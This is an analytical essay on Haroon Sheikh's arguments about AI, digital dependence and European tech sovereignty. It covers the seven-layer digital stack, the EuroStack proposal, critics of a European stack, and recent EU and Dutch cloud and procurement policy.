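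Their examples are mundane and fairly convincing. Google regarded itself as the only party in control of the metadata that its education software collected at two Dutch universities, and it could change the terms without asking. Dutch municipalities often let vendors design their AI systems, so every municipality that used a vendor's software also adopted that vendor's interpretation of national rules. Some of the companies with this kind of influence were Dutch, so buying from Dutch companies would not solve the problem.

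The authors expected more of this once companies sold AI as a service. Customers would have a choice at first, but later the big companies might offer AI only to those who also rented data storage from them or bought a whole package. That forecast has held up well. According to EuroStack, an industry group that wants Europe to supply more of its own digital technology, the best American models now come bundled with American cloud services.

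Later events fit their explanation less well. They thought the big companies would dominate because more users bring more data, and more data makes better algorithms. But OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies without a search engine or a social network. According to Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty*, they needed capital and computing power, and got both through partnerships with established companies. Power did concentrate, but data centres mattered more than the book's argument about user data would suggest.

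The electricity industry was similarly concentrated before the First World War, when General Electric, Westinghouse, Siemens and AEG grew through mergers and agreed to divide the world's export market among themselves. Governments later broke up monopolies in oil and electricity or turned them into public utilities. The Netherlands can't do that to Microsoft, so corporate power and foreign dependence are hard to separate in this debate.

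### The trouble with an "AI race"

Sheikh and colleagues had four objections to calling economic competition in AI a race. A race has one winner, but many countries gain when a technology spreads. It also has one finishing line, whereas Germany wants AI for its factories and Japan wants it to help care for an ageing population. The metaphor makes protecting rights look like a handicap, and it suggests that the leader can keep the technology at home. They thought the metaphor suited military competition better, because one country's advantage there is another's disadvantage.

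They compared AI with electricity again. Few countries can develop nuclear power, but many generate electricity in other ways and people everywhere use it. A country should therefore care less about having the leading laboratory and more about spreading the technology and training people to maintain it.

This is good advice, but it misses a difference between a generator and a chatbot. A country that buys a generator can keep running it after a quarrel with the seller, whereas the owner of a model used over the internet can cut off access in an afternoon. The benefits can therefore spread widely while control stays concentrated. This seemed a remote worry in 2021, when the authors noted that Europe depended on the United States for specialised chips but had unrestricted access "thanks to their friendly relations".

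### Running to keep up

In his May 2023 interview with de Jong, Sheikh seemed to treat technology more as a race. He said the Netherlands had left technology to the free market and now had to "run as fast as we can just to keep up". He called Dutch investments "virtually insignificant" compared with the "avalanche of funding" in China and the United States, though he gave no figures.

The interview and the book can be reconciled, since a country can fall behind even if nobody wins. But total investment is an odd measure for someone who cares about how well a technology spreads. A small country will always invest less than the two large ones, and much of the money in those two goes to the frontier laboratories that, according to the book, smaller countries should not fixate on.

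De Jong asked whether Europe could ever compete with China without sacrificing values such as privacy. Sheikh answered that innovation and the protection of values were "perfectly compatible". He said Europe's real failures were in the scale of its ambition, in strategy and planning, and in raising capital. He agreed that "we" were using privacy as an excuse. He also called it naive to believe that only Europeans think about values, or that all innovation comes from the state in China and from the market in the United States.

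The evidence for compatibility comes mostly from the book's history of car safety rules, which may be a poor guide to digital markets. A carmaker could still sell a safer model two years late, but in a digital market an earlier company may already have the customers, and its services may not work with anyone else's. Sheikh's point about capital is easier to support. The book describes European start-ups that American buyers or investors had tied to the US market. The best-known case is Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind.

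### A vertical world order

In June 2025 Sheikh gave his presentation on the geopolitics of digitalisation for ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society. He introduced the phase of digital sovereignty with a slide headed "Trump shock". The slide quotes an American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", Vice President Vance's warning against foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American companies, and President Trump's description of European fines as a "form of taxation".

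Sheikh said that Europe imports 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure and called the picture bad but not hopeless. The slide gives no source for the number. Project Syndicate gives roughly the same figure, but for digital technologies in general. A single percentage also doesn't show where Europe is dependent, and Sheikh's own framework shows that better.

The framework is the digital stack, in which technologies rest on top of each other and whoever controls one layer has some power over everything above it. Sheikh calls this a "vertical world order", in contrast to the side-by-side arrangement of states on a map. The philosophical background is Benjamin Bratton's book *The Stack*, which FreedomLab's *The Battle of Stacks (part 1)* connects with Sheikh's work. Sheikh distinguishes seven layers.

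The following example is an illustration, not one of his. A clerk at a Dutch town hall asks a chatbot to summarise a resident's objection to a parking decision. From top to bottom, the request depends on:

1. **Connected devices.** The clerk types on a laptop that probably runs an American operating system.
2. **Applications.** The chatbot is part of an American office package. The vendor can raise the price, and the town hall has years of documents in that package.
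3. **Intelligence.** An American company trained the model that writes the summary. In 2026 the US government briefly suspended access to two Anthropic models for users outside the United States, as Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* recounts.
4. **Cloud.** The model may run in a data centre near Amsterdam, but an American company operates it. Bria, in *European Digital Independence*, warns that the US CLOUD Act could require access to such data without European consent.
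5. **Networks.** Europe is strong here, because Nokia and Ericsson both make the equipment.
6. **Chips.** An American company designed the processors and a Taiwanese one made them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.
7. **Raw materials.** Chinese companies dominate the supply of rare earth metals, which many electronic devices need.

These dependencies would affect the clerk at very different speeds. The clerk would not notice a halt to Chinese metal exports for months, because existing machines would keep working, but would notice within hours if the US government ordered the model or the cloud service to stop. The town hall could protect itself against such an order by running an openly available model on its own servers, although it would still need foreign chips when it eventually replaced those servers.

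### EuroStack and its three tools

Sheikh presented EuroStack as a possible answer. The name refers to both a proposal and a related foundation. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025) sets out the proposal, which was written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, and lists Sheikh among the contributing experts. HiPEAC's *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control* describes the EuroStack foundation as a not-for-profit led by the European tech industry and chaired by Cristina Caffarra. The industry foundation's polemics are therefore not evidence of Sheikh's views.

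He listed three tools under a "full-stack approach", meaning a policy that treats the layers together. The first is "high impact digital services", presumably widely used services that would create demand for the European layers underneath. The second is a European sovereign technology fund, which would supply capital so that fewer promising companies have to look for it in America. The third is procurement, which would give European suppliers their first large customers. This would help companies that can't sell to public bodies without a track record and can't build a track record without customers. The slides contain no amounts or timetable.

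Sheikh also listed reasons why the plan might fail. He called political unity and the burden on public finances serious limitations. He kept these separate from the complaint that legislation prevents innovation, which he put in quotation marks. This matches what he told de Jong two years earlier.

Sheikh's replies to these obstacles are weak. He quotes the poet Hölderlin's line that where there is danger, the saving power also grows, and he says that Europe has achieved greater ideals. *Mission AI* gives better examples of such achievements in the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite navigation system Galileo, which European countries built together from a weak starting position. Airbus is an imperfect comparison, though, because an airliner design sells for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months.

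He also replied that "we have never really tried". Gaia-X, a Franco-German cloud project from 2019, supports him to some extent, although it looks like a counterexample. Its founders wanted common rules and standards to help European companies compete, more than a direct alternative to the American clouds, and they later admitted Microsoft, Google and Amazon as members. This leaves open who would pay for a serious attempt and how 27 governments would agree on which companies to fund.

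### Critics of a European stack

Some critics think Europe can't do it. EuroStack, which is not a neutral source on its opponents, has replied to a Foreign Policy article titled *Europe Will Never Be an AI Superpower*. According to EuroStack, the article recommends that Europe accept its place as a middle power and offer American companies cheap energy or quick building permits in return for access to the best models. EuroStack also quotes the article's charge of a "grotesque overestimation of European capabilities".

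The industry group concedes that Europe will not produce a challenger to the leading American language models. But it sees AI as one use of cloud, software and data, and it believes smaller, specialised models will be enough for much of industry. It also doubts that an American company could keep a promise of access if the president ordered otherwise. That doubt is its best argument, and the brief suspension of Anthropic's models makes it more credible. The bet on smaller models is riskier, because European companies will want the best models if those turn out to be much more useful in ordinary offices and factories.

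The economist Luis Garicano takes a middle position. By EuroStack's account, he wants Europe to adopt AI quickly, require different models to work together, and build a shared open model, somewhat behind the frontier, as insurance. EuroStack supports building the shared model but considers the interoperability rules hopeless, given Europe's record with digital regulation.

Others question whether Europe should copy the American system. Justin Nogarede told AK EUROPA that the EU should start from a clear public goal, and that it would then not put unlimited public money into language models. But one of his examples of such a goal is more technological independence, so he and Sheikh may disagree less about the aim than about the means. Ströbele Romero reports in *Any dependency is a bad thing* that Michiel Leenaars of the Dutch NLnet Foundation cares about whether people can control and replace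 a technology, wherever it comes from, which is a more practical test than the percentage that is imported.

It also makes Chinese open models tempting, since anyone can download them and run them locally. In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters grants that they are cheap and almost as powerful as their American competitors, but he objects to using them because he thinks the choice of partner decides fundamental questions of security. The strength of these models supports the WRR's claim that no country can keep AI within its borders. Sheikh devoted a slide to China's digital geopolitics in June 2025, but no statement by him on using Chinese models has been found.

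### What the EU and the Netherlands have done

The EU has adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, both still proposals when the council wrote its advice. These laws restrict what the largest platforms may do but don't create an alternative to those platforms. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Tech Sovereignty Package, which covers AI, chips, cloud services and open-source software. It includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve. One aim is to at least triple Europe's data centre capacity.

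The proposed act would sort cloud providers that serve public bodies into four levels of assurance. Rikap and Stan (2026), in *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?*, object that even the strictest level could include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An American company's European subsidiary could qualify if its data, staff, infrastructure and control stay in Europe. The provider would have to guarantee continuity whatever a foreign government asks, but if a government asks to see data, the auditing criteria require only a record of the request and the response.

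The practical case for this leniency is that the same three companies hold 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to Project Syndicate, so a strict ownership rule would leave many public bodies with few suppliers to choose from. But leniency weakens procurement as Sheikh's tool for building up European suppliers. Rikap and Stan counted 3,609 agreements between member states and these companies for AI or cloud technology, worth 10.8 billion euros. The biggest growth came in 2024 and 2025, just as governments began to talk about sovereignty.

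The Dutch record is similarly mixed. In July 2026 the cabinet chose a government cloud that is as sovereign as possible, using the state's own data centres where it can, and the first applications could follow by the end of the year (Monterie, *Kabinet kiest voor maximale digitale soevereiniteit*, 2026). Meanwhile the American company Fast Enterprises was building the tax authority's new VAT system, which is to process about 80 billion euros a year. Computable's *Digitale soevereiniteit blijft loze belofte* (2026) contrasts this contract with the cabinet's talk of sovereignty. Rathenau Instituut's *From digital dependence to digital autonomy* (2026) reports more broadly that Dutch schools, hospitals and government bodies are gradually losing control over their core processes.

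### From embedding to sovereignty

Sheikh's interest in sovereignty predates 2025. *Mission AI* cites a publication on strategic digital autonomy that he wrote with Paul Timmers in 2020, and he was using the seven layers by 2022. FreedomLab reports that his 2024 book *Atlas van de digitale wereld* deals with Europe's lack of a stack. Positioning was also one of the WRR's five tasks from the start.

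His emphasis seems to have shifted, however. The council's advice was mainly about fitting AI into Dutch society, and its chapter on other countries recommended cooperation. The ECP talk was almost entirely about dependence and power. The occasion partly explains that focus, but he kept returning to the theme. Digital Society Conference's *Haroon Sheikh* (2025), the notice for a keynote in November 2025, said he would show that a European approach is "feasible and necessary". CIO Platform's *Beyond digital dependence* (2026) announced another session on the causes of Europe's dependence.

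American policy explains this shift better than generative AI does. The 2021 text assumed friendly relations with the United States, and the "Trump shock" slide describes a government that no longer fits that assumption. EUISS's *Reining in the US ‘tech-industrial complex’* (2025) describes repeated American tariff threats against countries that regulate online content or enforce competition law. But Sheikh's interest predates Trump's second term, so that term can explain only the new urgency.

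Language models barely appear in the slides. "Intelligence" is one of seven layers, and the only specific example is South Korea's plan for a national model trained on Korean data. Generative AI may still have mattered to Sheikh, because it gave every office a reason to depend on a foreign model and cloud. The slides are brief notes for a talk, and he may have said much more about ChatGPT when he gave it.
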